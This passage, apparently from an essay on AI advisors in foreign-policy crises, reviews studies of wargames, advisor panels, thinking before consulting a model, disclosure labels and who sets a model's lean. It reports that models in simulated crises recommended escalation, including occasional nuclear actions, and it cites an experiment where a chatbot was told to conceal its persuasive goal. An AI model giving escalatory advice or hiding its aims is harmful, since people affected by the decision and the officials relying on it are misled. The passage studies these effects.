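| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The extra instructions were under 50 words long, and anyone can type them. No nuclear actions occurred with the de-escalation instruction, but they were already rare without it, at 0.08 per nation in each game, or about six across all ten games. Every version still became more escalatory over the two weeks. On the last day, the escalation score was 11.1 without changes and 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction.

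Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that users can adjust how much a model escalates, but it gives little evidence about whether the advice gets better because, as they acknowledge, they did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. A nation that disarmed every day would get the best possible score, even if its neighbour then took the valley. In the payoff example, an advisor that always recommends reassurance would score very well on this scale but lose 6 points whenever the rival was expansionist.

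Lowering the temperature also doesn't guarantee restraint. It makes a model give its most likely answer more often, and here that answer was apparently milder than the occasional extreme ones. A model whose most likely answer was to attack would become more consistently aggressive.

### Opposed advisors

Adding a second advisor with a different frame is appealing because competing frames tend to weaken each other when people read them together. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested a similar setup with 348 people in Japan, who made predictions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70 percent of the time, and then answered again.

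In the income task, people who disagreed with a unanimous panel of three AIs switched to its answer 84 percent of the time. When one AI dissented, they switched to the majority's answer only 44 percent of the time. The dissent also helped people keep correct answers when the majority was mistaken, which they did 60 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent when the panel was unanimous. But when five AIs split three to two, advice no longer improved accuracy.

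The AIs probably disagreed more often on hard cases, so dissent may not explain the whole difference. These tasks also had right answers, unlike a choice between frames. The results still suggest that a minister should hear one clear rival account rather than five.

Getting leaders to listen to the rival account is harder. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, people who had just read several advisors' answers preferred an advisor that shared their reasons over one that shared only their decision, by about 10 percentage points. When they chose advisors for new tasks, that preference almost disappeared, and they moved towards advisors that recommended what their own values favoured. A hawkish minister who can choose between a calm advisor and a tough one may stop consulting the calm one.

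Having an AI argue the dissenting view may help junior staff more than it changes the decision. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), an AI played devil's advocate in groups where some members had less power than others. One junior member said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But junior members described the AI's influence on the outcome as subtle, and one doubted that it was worth the effort.

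### Forming a view first

An official could also write down a view of the crisis before opening the chatbot. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read conflicting documents about a civic decision and write an essay defending a choice. Some could use a model from the start, some only in the last third of the session, and some not at all.

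With 30 minutes, people who began without the model wrote better essays and remembered the documents better. With only 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start did better. The advice to think first therefore suits a ministry planning next year's border policy but may not suit a duty officer with ten minutes. Time pressure also seems to make people rely more on the model. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own first judgment slightly more weight than the AI's, but the weight they gave the AI's rose when they were short of time.

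When there isn't time to write anything, choosing what to read first may still help. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people real product reviews and AI summaries that sometimes contradicted them. The summaries had more influence on people who read them first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful even when the summary had influenced them more. Similarly, an official could read a few original cables before the model's summary of them.

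Thinking first has a drawback if the first view is wrong, because a suspicious minister who has written "they are testing us" may defend it. Writing down an estimate that leaves room for doubt would be better, since AI advice seems to make people less willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35 percent of the time without AI advice and 1 percent of the time with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice to only 7 percent. "I don't know" is often the right answer to whether a rival wants security or territory, and a leader who admits this has more reason to choose steps that are easy to reverse.

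### Telling users about the lean

Telling users that they are talking to an AI barely changes how much it persuades them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

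A framing habit involves no secret instructions to disclose, so the closest equivalent would be to disclose a test result. For example, users could be told that the model described most of a set of past border crises as coordination failures, including several that turned out to be deliberate probes. Nobody appears to have tested such a notice, and warnings about slanted autocomplete failed. Specific notices should work better than vague ones. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, telling people that the model leaned towards the opposing party reduced persuasion significantly more than telling them that models have biases in general.

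That experiment also shows a downside of disclosure. The model's arguments supported the view that most economists hold, but the strong warning still cut the share of people who fully reversed a misconception from 34 to 22 percent. A notice about a model's habit of emphasizing stability would similarly make some officials dismiss calm advice even when it was right.

### Who should set the lean?

If a government leaves its AI advisor's lean alone, the company that trained the model decides what that lean is, perhaps without anyone there having thought about border crises. Lasser objects that this gives companies a power no unelected body should have, and suggests that citizens might one day vote on parts of the instructions a government gives its AI systems. Lasser also sees a danger in success, because a government whose staff all lean the same way would have less internal disagreement and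 might make the same mistake everywhere at once.

In the payoff example, the chance that the eastern government wants only security is a question of fact, and no minister, voter or company should be able to set it at 65 percent because they like the resulting policy. Independent testers could check a model's estimates against past crises whose outcomes the model doesn't know. Elected leaders should decide how bad losing the valley would be compared with fighting over it, because that is a question of values. They should state their answer openly to the model instead of adopting whatever answer its tone implies.

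In December 2025, Reuters reported that the United States would require AI vendors to measure political bias in models sold to the federal government. A similar requirement could cover how often a model recommends force, which countries it gives that advice to, and how it describes the dispute. Publishing every result would let rivals predict the advice, so a legislature might give the details only to a committee with security clearance, as many legislatures already do with intelligence.
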